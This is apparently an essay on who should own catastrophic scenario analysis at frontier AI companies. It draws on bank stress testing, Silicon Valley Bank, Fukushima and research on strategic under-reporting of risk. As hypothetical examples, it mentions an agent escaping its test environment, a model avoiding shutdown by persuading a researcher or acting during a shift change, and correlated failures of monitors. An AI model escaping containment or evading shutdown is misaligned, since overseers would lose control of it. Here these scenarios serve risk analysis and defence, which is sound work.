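# Who should own catastrophic scenario analysis inside a frontier AI company

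## What scenario analysis is and what owning it involves

Catastrophic scenario analysis is the part of risk management in which a company describes how its product could cause a disaster, estimates how likely and how severe that disaster would be, and checks whether its safeguards would hold. Finance, aviation and nuclear power have long done this work. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, started more recently, and it is not always clear who inside them should do it. The product team knows the model best but is also responsible for meeting the release date. An internal auditor or outside expert has less at stake in the launch but usually knows less about the model.

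A catastrophic scenario is a written chain of events by which a model could cause mass death, very large economic damage or lasting loss of human control. People differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques from other industries, loosely sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The AI company xAI sets thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage from malicious use, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices.

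### Scenarios, stress tests and model evaluations

Koessler and Schuett describe the usual procedure for scenario analysis. A group picks a few driving forces, the events or trends that matter most, and writes a story for each consistent combination of them. If the driving forces were whether developers publish their models and whether governments regulate strictly, the group would write four stories. It then searches each story for risks and plans a response. For emergencies, the group can start from a list of worst cases, such as a model leaking or "escaping" into the internet, and work out what would follow. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, and that the technique gives no guidance on which driving forces to pick. The result depends heavily on what the participants know.

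A stress test checks a scenario against a limit. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defines the terms for banks in its guidance *Stress testing* (2026). A bank takes an adverse scenario, meaning economic conditions much worse than the baseline, and calculates whether its capital would stay above a minimum ratio. The scenario has to be "severe but plausible". Supervisors issued principles for such tests in 2009 to address weaknesses that the financial crisis had exposed, and the Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced them. An AI company's counterpart to the minimum ratio is its release limit, the level of assessed risk above which the company's own rules delay or block a release. This limit is much less precise than a capital ratio and is not always a number.

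The Basel Committee defines a reverse stress test as one that starts from an adverse outcome, such as insolvency, and identifies the scenarios that could lead to it. *Reverse stress testing* (2023), guidance from the PRA, a British bank supervisor, requires firms to test their business plans "to failure". The closest technique in Koessler and Schuett's review is the fishbone method, in which a group writes the undesired event at the head of a diagram and keeps asking how it might occur. They suggest applying it to a model that avoids its own shutdown during a test. The group might ask whether the model could persuade a researcher to leave it running, or act during a change of shift, when nobody is watching.

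Working backward is useful because an analyst who starts from the disaster has to name the safeguard that would have prevented it. An analyst reasoning forward can stop when the story starts to look unlikely and report that nothing much happens. But a fishbone diagram handles only straight causal chains and misses feedback loops, such as competing companies that each cut corners because the others do.

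Scenario analysis also differs from model evaluation, which measures what a model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into practice networks, and records how often it succeeds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI-testing research organisation METR, companies commit to such evaluations to learn whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable severe harm. A success rate is useful evidence for a scenario, but the scenario also needs facts from outside the model, such as who can use it, what it connects to and how quickly anyone would notice trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticises capability thresholds because they show that harm is possible but often leave out the surrounding threats. A company then has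 trouble justifying its safeguards because they are no longer tied to any concrete accident.

### Six decisions

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model that can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself using software tools. The company is still testing the model in a sealed computer environment. Before the release, it must write the scenario in which the agent leaves that environment and harms an outside organisation.

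The owner of a piece of this work is whoever holds the decision over it and answers for its quality. There are at least six decisions to hold:

1. Choosing the scenarios. The escape has to get onto the list before anyone studies it, perhaps at the expense of another case.
2. Setting the severity. The agent might deface one website, or it might disable a hospital network and go on to copy itself elsewhere. The escape is the same in both versions, and only the harsher one leads towards catastrophe.
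3. Supplying the technical evidence, such as evaluation results, activity logs and the details of how the test environment connects to the internet.
4. Challenging the draft. A challenge is a critical review by people who are able to dispute the scenario and get it changed.
5. Approving the final version, and with it whatever the scenario implies for the release.
6. Checking the whole process, including whether the challenge had any effect.

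Banks already divide the work in roughly this way, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also assigns roles. The Basel Committee asks banks to specify who develops and approves scenarios, who builds and validates the models behind them, who reports and challenges the results, and who uses them. The board is ultimately responsible but may delegate development to senior managers or a stress testing committee. A bank that leaves a material risk out of its scenarios should explain and document the omission. This rule matters because without it there would be no record of the choice of scenarios for anyone to dispute later.

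The six decisions call for different people. An engineer can report that the test environment has an outbound connection without having any say in how much damage the scenario assumes, and a director can approve a scenario without being able to write one. Some roles should not be combined, though. An author who reviews their own draft is only proofreading it, and a manager who ran the process is badly placed to certify it. Severity needs watching most closely, because a company could carry out the other five steps faithfully and still end up with a well-evidenced, properly approved scenario about a harm as minor as a defaced website. That would be softening, which means making a scenario milder than the evidence warrants, intentionally or not.

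### The three lines model

The three lines model is the best-known scheme for dividing up risk work. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, places them in the late 1990s or early 2000s and notes that the model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The standard versions come from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (IIA, 2013) distinguishes functions that own and manage risks, functions that oversee them, and functions that provide independent assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that a process works.

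In an AI company, the first line is the teams that build and ship models and so create the risk. The second line is the risk function, which supports, monitors and challenges those teams. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

The board sits outside the lines of defence, which the IIA described in 2013 as serving boards and senior management. The IIA accepted that external auditors and regulators could count as additional lines, but noted that they generally gather less extensive information about risk than insiders do. It also acknowledged that second-line risk functions "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because they belong to management.

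The IIA revised the model in 2020 and dropped the word "defence", which, according to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), had connotations of controlling and avoiding risk. The revision also loosened the model's structure, which matters more for AI companies. In 2013 the IIA held that risk management is normally strongest with three separate and clearly identified lines. In the 2020 version the lines are roles that don't require a particular organisational structure, and a company may blend the first two. On that reading, a safety team inside the research division could count as second line, even if it shares a boss with the people whose work it challenges.

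A company can create more distance by having its head of risk report directly to the board, but the IIA maintains that even then second-line roles are "never fully independent from management". Calling a risk function independent can therefore only mean that it has no product or research duties. The IIA claims independence from management for only one internal function, internal audit. Auditors protect that independence by making no management decisions and by declining to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run.

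Schuett worked out which roles in an AI company would belong to each line. His first line runs from research leads, or from product managers at a large technology company, up to the executive in charge of research or product. He prefers a single executive because splitting the responsibility tends to dilute it. He lists scenario planning and wargaming among the methods first-line teams could use to identify risks. For the second line he proposes the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. He leans against giving this role to existing safety, ethics or policy teams because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

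In Schuett's scheme, internal audit assesses the work of the other two groups. It might commission a red team, which attacks a system to expose its weaknesses, to find out whether those groups had identified all the relevant risks. He treats external audit as a complement, since outsiders may lack context and usually see only a snapshot. When he wrote, he found no public sign that the large technology companies or the smaller research labs had adopted the model.

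Many other companies had adopted the model. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, three quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. Nobody can run a randomised trial on company structures, and firms implement the model so differently that comparisons are hard. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit*, the British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the model had failed, partly because the lines had blurred and because front-line staff, whose pay rewarded revenue, had more standing than the people in risk, compliance and audit. So the model is useful for describing roles, but it offers little evidence about who should fill them.

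### Three criteria for an owner

Schuett collects several known failures of the model from its critics: risk-takers with incentives to put profit first, risk functions that sit too close to those risk-takers, reviewers who lack the expertise to dispute technical practices, and a second line that sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Together with the banking commission's point about standing, these failures suggest three criteria for choosing an owner.

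Independence depends on whether the owner's pay, promotion or targets are tied to the release. Access to technical detail depends on whether the owner can read the logs, run tests on the model and question the engineers without the product team choosing what to hand over. The last criterion, power to get a result acted on, depends on whether the owner's finding can change the scenario or hold up the release, and on who may overrule it.

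It is hard to find all three together. In the example, the engineer who built the test environment has excellent access but has probably spent months working towards the launch. A consultant on a two-week contract doesn't care about the launch date, but may want another contract and would spend most of the two weeks learning how the system works. Neither of them can stop the release. The chief executive can, but may have more at stake in it than anyone else.

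The importance of each criterion also depends on the decision. Supplying evidence mainly requires access, while checking the process requires independence. A challenge requires all of the criteria to some degree, because even a reviewer who understands the system and is independent of the product team achieves nothing if that team can ignore the comments.

### Scenarios that nobody imagined

The analysis described so far depends on somebody being able to imagine the disaster. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer say they think it is dangerous to rely on this. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They write that a company can gather the smartest people it knows, have them tell stories about plausible dangers, and derive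 warning signs from each story. The list of dangers will still be incomplete, possibly with fatal results, because a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may do things nobody could have expected. The list is also not a representative sample of the dangers it omits, since it contains only those that people can describe concretely.

They found support for this in the company frameworks of early 2025. Anthropic's policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated threat carried substantial risk. It left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that capability well enough. Later that year, the Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic's policy did not specify how the company would look for new kinds of risk before deployment, although its red teaming and its rewards for outsiders who report flaws could help. Collman and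 colleagues want companies to estimate total risk, including the chance that they have failed to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous capability. They want companies to then halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

Admittedly, no list is complete, and Ziosi and colleagues still count identifying events without historical precedent among the field's open problems. But the estimate that Collman and colleagues ask for also comes from human judgement, and they accept that it may be a guess. A scenario can also be useful without being right. Suppose a reverse stress test of the escaped agent shows that many routes out of the test environment pass through one network connection. Removing that connection closes those routes, along with any others through it that nobody wrote down.

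This protects against unimagined uses of a known exit, but a capable enough system might find an exit that wasn't on anyone's diagram. The objection therefore applies to every possible owner, and it gives whoever owns the analysis a reason to state how much risk the list might be missing.

It leaves open who should own the analysis, however, and that choice can affect which suspected dangers get listed. In the petroleum industry, Collman and colleagues explain in the essay, an "unknown" risk is one that the institution did not expect, even if somebody knew about it. No owner can list a danger that nobody has thought of, but an engineer in the example may already suspect that the test environment leaks. Whether that suspicion gets onto the list depends a good deal on who keeps the list and on what the engineer would risk by speaking up three weeks before a release.

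## How a shipping schedule softens a scenario

Even if the engineer speaks up and the leak in the test environment goes onto the list, the scenario still has to get through three weeks of drafting, review and approval by people who are also preparing a launch. Without writing anything false, they can make the scenario milder at six points: the choice of cases, the severity of the event, the assumed strength of the safeguards, the probability, the wording of the summary, and the deadline for the work.

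Softened scenarios are unusually well documented at Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that served technology companies and failed in March 2023. The bank had put its customers' deposits mainly into long-dated securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the failure, describes the bank's scenarios and the assumptions behind them in enough detail to compare them with what happened.

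### Six points of softening

An omitted case is hard to dispute because there is nothing to object to. The bank's board had a formal statement of the risks it would accept, which included only one interest rate test, a gradual fall of one percentage point over twelve months. The statement left out a rise in rates and the bank's long-term measure of interest rate risk, which had exceeded its limit on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee received reports of those breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them. In the AI example, a team might study an escape by the version that customers will use and leave out the less restricted version that staff already run internally, on the grounds that the company isn't releasing it.

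How severe a scenario is often depends on how fast it unfolds. In 2021 supervisors criticised the bank's main scenario for a cash shortage because the trouble built up over time instead of arriving at once. A later version still assumed that a material part of the withdrawals would come only after the first thirty days. According to the Federal Reserve, customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March 2023 and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, together roughly 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. Whoever writes a scenario about an escaped agent makes a similar choice about how long the agent runs before somebody notices. An agent that runs for ten minutes defaces a website, while one that runs for a long weekend might reach the hospital network.

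The third point is how well the safeguards work. Suppose the escape scenario relies on two of them, a monitor that flags suspicious commands and a filter on outgoing traffic, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together one time in ten thousand. But if both depend on the same logging service, and outages of that service cause most of their failures, they fail together close to one time in a hundred. By leaving out the logging service, the scenario's author can make the estimated chance of a joint failure almost a hundred times lower.

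Banks made a related mistake before the financial crisis. In the speech *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, pointed out that firms had to assume how far the prices of different assets would move together. In a crisis those correlations head towards one, so holdings that looked like protection against each other fall at the same time. Silicon Valley Bank neglected a more basic safeguard. It was counting on emergency funding, but it did not test its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022 and had pledged little collateral there.

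Probability is the easiest number to adjust when the record is short. If an agent has made no escape in 200 independent test runs, the data are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an escape rate of about 1.5 per cent. An author could use the same log to support either "no escapes observed" or "up to 1.5 per cent". The choice of period also affects how severe a scenario looks. British banks had to simulate a one-in-25-year downturn. Haldane calculated that the worst growth figure in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4 per cent, whereas in data going back to 1857 the average one-in-25-year outcome was −3.8 per cent. A bank using the recent data would have followed the rule but tested itself against a recession less than half as deep.

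Then somebody writes a summary, which may be all the people approving the release have time to read. From July 2022, Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals. By the end of August the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion, a figure that was probably too low because of the assumption about late withdrawals. Managers and supervisors both called the shortfall "operational", meaning that the bank had the assets but had not yet arranged to turn enough of them into cash. The word made it sound like a paperwork problem, but the Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall violated the liquidity regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action.

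The deadline affects all the other points. When the Bank of England and the financial regulator asked banks to run a severe new scenario, some replied that they did the exercise once a year and that a new one would take months. Haldane concluded that the tests were for managing regulation rather than risk, and called them "regulatory camouflage". An AI team with three weeks left has a similar excuse for reusing last year's scenario. It can also stop testing on the due date and report that it found no escape route, without adding that it tried only half the routes on its list. A reviewer who comes in late has little chance of getting changes made, because a fix that would have taken a day in the first week could now delay the launch.

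### Deliberate shading and honest optimism

These changes look the same on paper whether or not their author meant to mislead anyone. "Shading" here means deliberately softening a scenario. The author reports a milder scenario than they know the evidence supports, whereas an honest optimist believes the milder one.

Haldane describes a series of seminars about stress tests that the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, began holding with banks a few years before the crisis. At the first meeting, the officials asked what stresses the firms routinely tested, and the firms described very modest ones. The officials wondered whether the bankers had forgotten what a crisis was like or found its knock-on effects too difficult to model. One banker gave a simpler explanation, which left the others looking at their shoes. Nobody had any incentive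 to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad they would probably lose their bonus and perhaps their job, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

This is a single anecdote about an unnamed person, told after the crisis had made it look prophetic. But the official who told it was in the room, and it is direct testimony about motive, which the statistical studies cannot provide.

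People can soften a scenario honestly, through what Haldane calls disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate rare events that happened long ago. They judge an event less likely the longer it has been since the last one, and below some threshold they treat its probability as zero. The decade before 2007 was exceptionally calm, and banks fed their models large amounts of data from that decade, which the models fitted closely. When Haldane extended the sample for a group of British banks to include the crisis, one standard measure of their risk rose by almost 60 per cent on average. Frontier AI companies are more exposed to this than banks because their data contains no earlier catastrophe.

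The two kinds need different remedies. Taking the launch date out of an optimist's job description doesn't improve that person's memory, and threatening a penalty has little effect on someone who is sure they are right. Optimists need evidence from outside their own experience. Independence from profit doesn't cure their optimism. Haldane wanted the authorities to design the scenarios, partly because they should be more resistant to disaster myopia. But in the same speech he conceded that officials are just as likely to succumb to it, and that the tests they had required before the crisis relied too heavily on the calm years.

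In practice it is often impossible to tell which kind it is. In April 2022, after its long-term interest rate measure had breached its limit, Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. The measured risk fell, although the bank still held the same securities and owed the same deposits. The bank had some support for the change from a consultant's study and in-house analysis, but the Federal Reserve judged that support poor. In October the bank revised two assumptions in its cash test, which lowered the amount it needed for thirty days by about $8 billion and $5 billion, together more than two thirds of the August shortfall.

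The Federal Reserve states in its summary of the review that the bank changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured". In the detailed chapter, it is more careful and calls management's intent behind the October changes "not clear" from the governance records or from interviews with supervisors. It adds that the changes were materially less conservative and came during severe shortfalls. This is good evidence of softening but weaker evidence of shading.

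An author who checks an alarming result for errors may accept a reassuring one without checking. Each correction is honest, but they all make the scenario less severe. Someone working towards a launch has more reason than most to welcome reassuring results.

### A model of the decision to shade

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how a deadline can change what an owner reports.

Let p be a scenario's true risk score, which its owner knows, and let L be the release limit. The release goes ahead if the reported score is at or below L. A higher score delays it and imposes a penalty D on the owner, which could include a lost bonus, a missed target and colleagues' anger. The owner can lower the reported score by x, at an expected penalty of kx²/2, where k measures how strict the environment is. This expected penalty combines the chance of being found out with the consequences. Because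 x is squared, the penalty is disproportionately higher for large distortions, as it would be if they were easier to detect.

When p is already below the limit, the owner has nothing to gain and reports it truthfully. When p is above the limit, only two options make sense. The owner can tell the truth and pay D, or can shade the score by exactly p − L, so that it lands on the limit. Shading by less would bring the penalty and the delay, while shading by more would add to the penalty without gaining anything. The owner therefore shades when

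k(p − L)²/2 < D, which is the same as p − L < √(2D/k).

With L = 10, D = 2 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 2, so the owner understates any score between 10 and 12. The table shows the result for two true scores, then for different values of D and k.

| True score | Cost of delay (D) | Strictness (k) | Expected penalty for reporting 10 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.125 | 10 |
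| 13 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 11.5 |
| 11.5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

A company can lower D by taking schedule duties away from the owner, or raise k through effective challenge, because a critical reviewer is more likely to notice the distortion. In this model, either cutting D to a quarter or quadrupling k halves the range of scores that the owner shades. Because the range varies with the square root of D, halving D shrinks it only from 2 to about 1.4.

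In the model, shaded scores pile up exactly at the limit, and no reported scores fall between 10 and 12. An auditor who saw a dozen scenarios rated just acceptable and none rated slightly too dangerous would therefore have a reason to ask for the drafts. But a company that assesses only a handful of scenarios a year may never have enough to show the pattern.

The conclusion that the owner reports the worst score honestly depends on the penalty growing with the size of the distortion, which may not hold for a catastrophe. The banker in Haldane's story expected a rescue after a severe shock, so the bank would bear the least of the cost in the worst cases. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to punish the person who understated it. People who read the scenario would then have to impose the penalty before the event.

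The model also assumes that the owner knows p, but the evidence usually supports a range. If that range is 9 to 13, the owner can report 10 and no one could prove it was a lie. Vague evidence lowers k even when the reviewers are diligent. The model leaves out honest optimists, because someone who sincerely believes that the score is 9 has no decision to make about shading.

### Two tasks and one deadline

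So far the owner's only choice has been which number to report. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an earlier choice, how an employee divides attention among several tasks. If an employer can measure one task well and another badly, and offers a strong reward for the first, the employee puts more effort into it and less into the second. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores might spend more time drilling pupils for the test and less on their curiosity. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus. The employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another.

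Everyone in the company knows whether a model shipped on time, but the quality of a catastrophic scenario is very hard to judge. If no disaster follows, the scenario may have been excellent, or it may have been careless and the company lucky. An engineer responsible for both the launch and the scenario could therefore neglect the scenario without ever deliberately understating the risk. In the last week before release, the engineer might have time either to fix a bug that is delaying the launch or to examine one more way the model could escape the test environment, and nobody will complain if the escape route goes unexamined.

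Senior managers at Silicon Valley Bank had one-sided rewards. The Federal Reserve's review found that their pay depended on short-term earnings and equity returns through 2022 and included no measures of risk. Challenge was also weak. The bank lacked an adequate second line to dispute assumptions about interest rates, and it had no chief risk officer between April and December 2022. In the model's terms, D was high and k was low when the bank made its October changes. The review covers only one bank, so it can't show that the bank would have acted differently under other arrangements.

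Once the jobs are split, the engineer who no longer writes the scenario has less reason to spend time on it, but still holds most of the knowledge it needs. Holmström and Milgrom's argument is therefore a clearer case for taking the launch target away from whoever judges the scenario than for taking engineers out of the analysis.

### Evidence from banks' own risk estimates

Researchers can test the idea behind the model in banking, because banks report their own risk, must fund themselves with more capital (their shareholders' money) when the reported risk is high, and later find out what they actually lost. Capital is expensive, especially for a bank that has little of it.

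*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines the value at risk that banks report for their trading desks. Value at risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. It works well for detecting under-reporting because the same test applies however much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes more risk should report a larger figure, but any bank's losses should exceed its own figure about 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. If they exceed it much more often, the bank has probably set it too low.

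Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches per quarter, close to what honest reporting would produce. But the average was only 0.09 before the crisis and rose to 1.52 in 2007–2009. To separate incentives from bad luck, the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. They found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, more than twice the overall average. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations, after poor stock returns, and when the whole financial system was under stress.

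A bank in trouble might simply have a poor model. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. Supervisors count a bank's breaches over a year and treat the bank more strictly once the count reaches five. A bank with four has a lot to lose from another breach, whereas a bank with five has already incurred much of the extra compliance cost. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. A fifth breach might be a sign of a worse model, but Begley and colleagues think it unlikely that model quality changes sharply at that point, and their main result held when they controlled for past breaches. The finding is a reason for an AI company to be wary of one-time penalties, because an owner whose scenarios are already under special scrutiny may have little left to lose by shading the next one.

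They describe a trade-off close to the one in the model. A bank that under-reports its risk saves capital now but may face a penalty later if anyone detects it. They also found a possible method of under-reporting. Reported risk normally rises after markets have been volatile, but the link was weaker at banks with little capital, which may have used their freedom in estimating volatility to choose lower figures.

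*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports an even closer comparison. In 2007 Germany began to let large banks use their own estimates of a borrower's chance of default to calculate how much capital they had to hold. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models, one portfolio at a time. So for several years, two banks lending to the same company could both estimate its chance of default within a year, while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

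On average, the estimates that affected capital were lower than actual default rates, while the others did not show the same bias. Behn and colleagues calculated that using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. Banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans than on the comparison loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk and charged for it. The underestimation was greater at banks that were short of capital, and the gap between required capital and actual losses was wider where the rules gave the bank more discretion. Behn and colleagues accept that other interpretations are possible, but think the most natural one is that banks used that discretion to reduce their capital requirements.

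When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate didn't change significantly, so banks don't seem to have gone back and lowered old numbers. The bias was greater in new loans. Estimates for loans issued in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans issued in the year before it. Approval by supervisors did not prevent this. Behn and colleagues compare it to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. At an AI company, a reviewer who only compares successive drafts of a scenario could miss this kind of softening, because it may enter through the assumptions and the choice of evidence before there is a first draft.

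Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in loans that several banks make together. Within such a group, the banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for loans that were large, risky or opaque. Opacity makes an estimate harder for an outsider to dispute, and the future behaviour of a new AI system is especially opaque.

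All three studies are about the cost of capital, not deadlines. They show that an estimate tends to come out lower when the party producing it would have to pay for a higher one. The estimates they cover are eventually checked against actual results, in a regulated industry with penalties for getting them wrong. An AI company's estimate of a catastrophe gets no such check in ordinary years, which suggests that the temptation to lower it could be at least as strong, although a company whose staff sincerely fear the catastrophe also has a motive to resist that a trading desk lacks.

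### A tsunami estimate that waited for more study

Sometimes the owner doesn't change an alarming estimate but delays acting on it. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the Japanese electricity company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. They based the calculation on a government body's view that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. The plant's main buildings stood on ground about 10 metres above the sea, and the company's official estimate of tsunami height was below 6 metres.

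TEPCO's managers asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the estimation method, and kept the existing, lower estimate in the meantime instead of ordering a new sea wall. The company gave its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant, cut off its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

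The managers had some grounds for waiting. Experts disagreed about the government body's view, and a company cannot rebuild a plant after every worrying calculation. Japanese courts acquitted the former executives of criminal negligence. But the managers resolved their uncertainty in favor of the milder estimate, and the plant kept running on it while the experts deliberated. The company could have taken cheaper precautions before the study was complete, such as waterproofing rooms that held electrical equipment.

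In this case there was no launch date, and delay favoured the milder scenario. When an AI company is facing a release, the same request for more study is a precaution only if the release waits for the study. If the company goes ahead with the release while the study continues, it has adopted the milder scenario without having to defend it.

### Schedule pressure at AI companies

Public reports about AI companies mostly concern the time allowed for testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient,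 partly through automated tests, and its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can repeat in hours what once took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. But automated tests are less able to replace the slow exploration in which a tester stumbles on something nobody had thought to test for. This exploration adds cases to the list, and a team short of time is likely to drop that work first.

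In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), *The Washington Post* described the release of GPT-4o that May. According to employees, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

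Both reports describe pressure and lost time, but neither documents anyone softening a scenario by removing a case, lowering a severity or rewording a result to save a date. The shorter tests don't prove that the conclusions were wrong, either. To establish softening, an investigator would need an earlier version of a scenario, a milder later version, and a record of the evidence available when each was written. The Federal Reserve could reconstruct the changes at Silicon Valley Bank because the bank had to keep such records and show them to its supervisors. An AI company could make the same kind of reconstruction possible by keeping every dated draft, with the reason for each change and the name of the person who asked for it.

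## Product and research teams as owners

Product and research teams will supply much of any scenario even if somebody else owns it, because they have most of the facts. In the example of the escaping agent, one engineer built the test environment, and another knows which tools the agent can use and what those tools have permission to do. Anyone else writing the scenario would have to start by asking those two engineers.

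### The case for the first line

These facts change quickly. If somebody lets the agent install extra software ten days before the release so that it can finish a coding test, the team knows the same day. A risk department that reviews the scenario once a month could approve a careful but outdated description of the system.

The team can also fix the problems it finds. If its engineers notice that the monitor and the traffic filter depend on the same logging service, they can start separating the two that afternoon. A reviewer from another department would first have to convince the team that the problem was real, then wait for someone to have time to fix it.

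People also take the analysis more seriously when they are responsible for it. Engineers who receive a scenario from another department can object, sometimes correctly, that the department misunderstood the system, but they can't say that about a scenario they wrote themselves. Taking the analysis away from them might make the model less safe if they came to see catastrophes as the risk department's responsibility.

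A release date can put pressure on product and research teams, but they can do much of the scenario analysis long before it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a company should do most of its risk management before the final training run begins. Safeguards such as strong containment take a long time to build, and teams are under less pressure to compromise when the deadline is months away. At that stage, the research team may be the only people who know what the company is about to build. But nobody can measure a model that doesn't exist yet, so Campos and colleagues leave measurement and the search for unexpected risks until training is under way. The team would therefore still be revising its estimates close to the launch.

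### Naming a risk owner

Most of the people behind that framework work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They define a risk owner as a person responsible for managing a particular risk. The company would enter that person's name in a risk register, a continually updated list of its risks. The register would also list the level of risk before and after safeguards, the measurements that track it, and a plan of action with deadlines and resources.

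The owner in this scheme is a senior manager. For the escaping agent, it would probably be the head of research, who can move people and money, rather than the engineer who built the test environment. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues also insist that the managers who make decisions about a risk must not be the people who advise on and challenge those decisions, because they expect short-term pressures such as deadlines would otherwise dominate. Owning a risk is therefore a narrower job than owning the whole scenario analysis. The head of research would be responsible for keeping the agent contained, but would have to contend with someone else's assessment of how bad an escape could be.

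Few companies have published the names or even the job titles of their risk owners. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on how clearly they assigned ownership of risks. Only Microsoft explicitly designated owners, by delegating authority to particular senior executives, and it scored 75 per cent. Nvidia and Anthropic scored 50 per cent. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer owned all the company's AI risks or advised the people who did. Nine of the twelve companies scored 25 per cent or less. The scores cover only what the companies had written down, so some may have owners they haven't made public.

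xAI was among the companies that scored 25 per cent, and it has since rewritten its framework. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version from December of that year, the company stated that it designated risk owners and made them responsible for reducing the risks, watching for incidents and carrying out periodic audits. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It still provides for risk owners, now under the heading of incident reporting, but the audits have gone from their duties. That is an improvement in one respect, since people shouldn't audit their own work. However, xAI gives no name or job title for any owner. It also reports having written scenarios that cover the causes, harms and mitigations of its most significant risks, without specifying who writes or approves them.

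xAI's short section on governance is nearly identical in wording to a passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. There OpenAI makes two of its legal entities responsible for complying with the law in America and Europe, and refers readers to another document for details of how it decides on releases. A legal entity can pay a fine, but it can't notice that a test environment leaks. The argument that owners take a scenario more seriously depends on there being a particular person whose scenario it is.

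### Boeing's 737 MAX

The strongest evidence against leaving the analysis to the people who build the product comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft was an update of Boeing's best-selling airliner, with larger engines that changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

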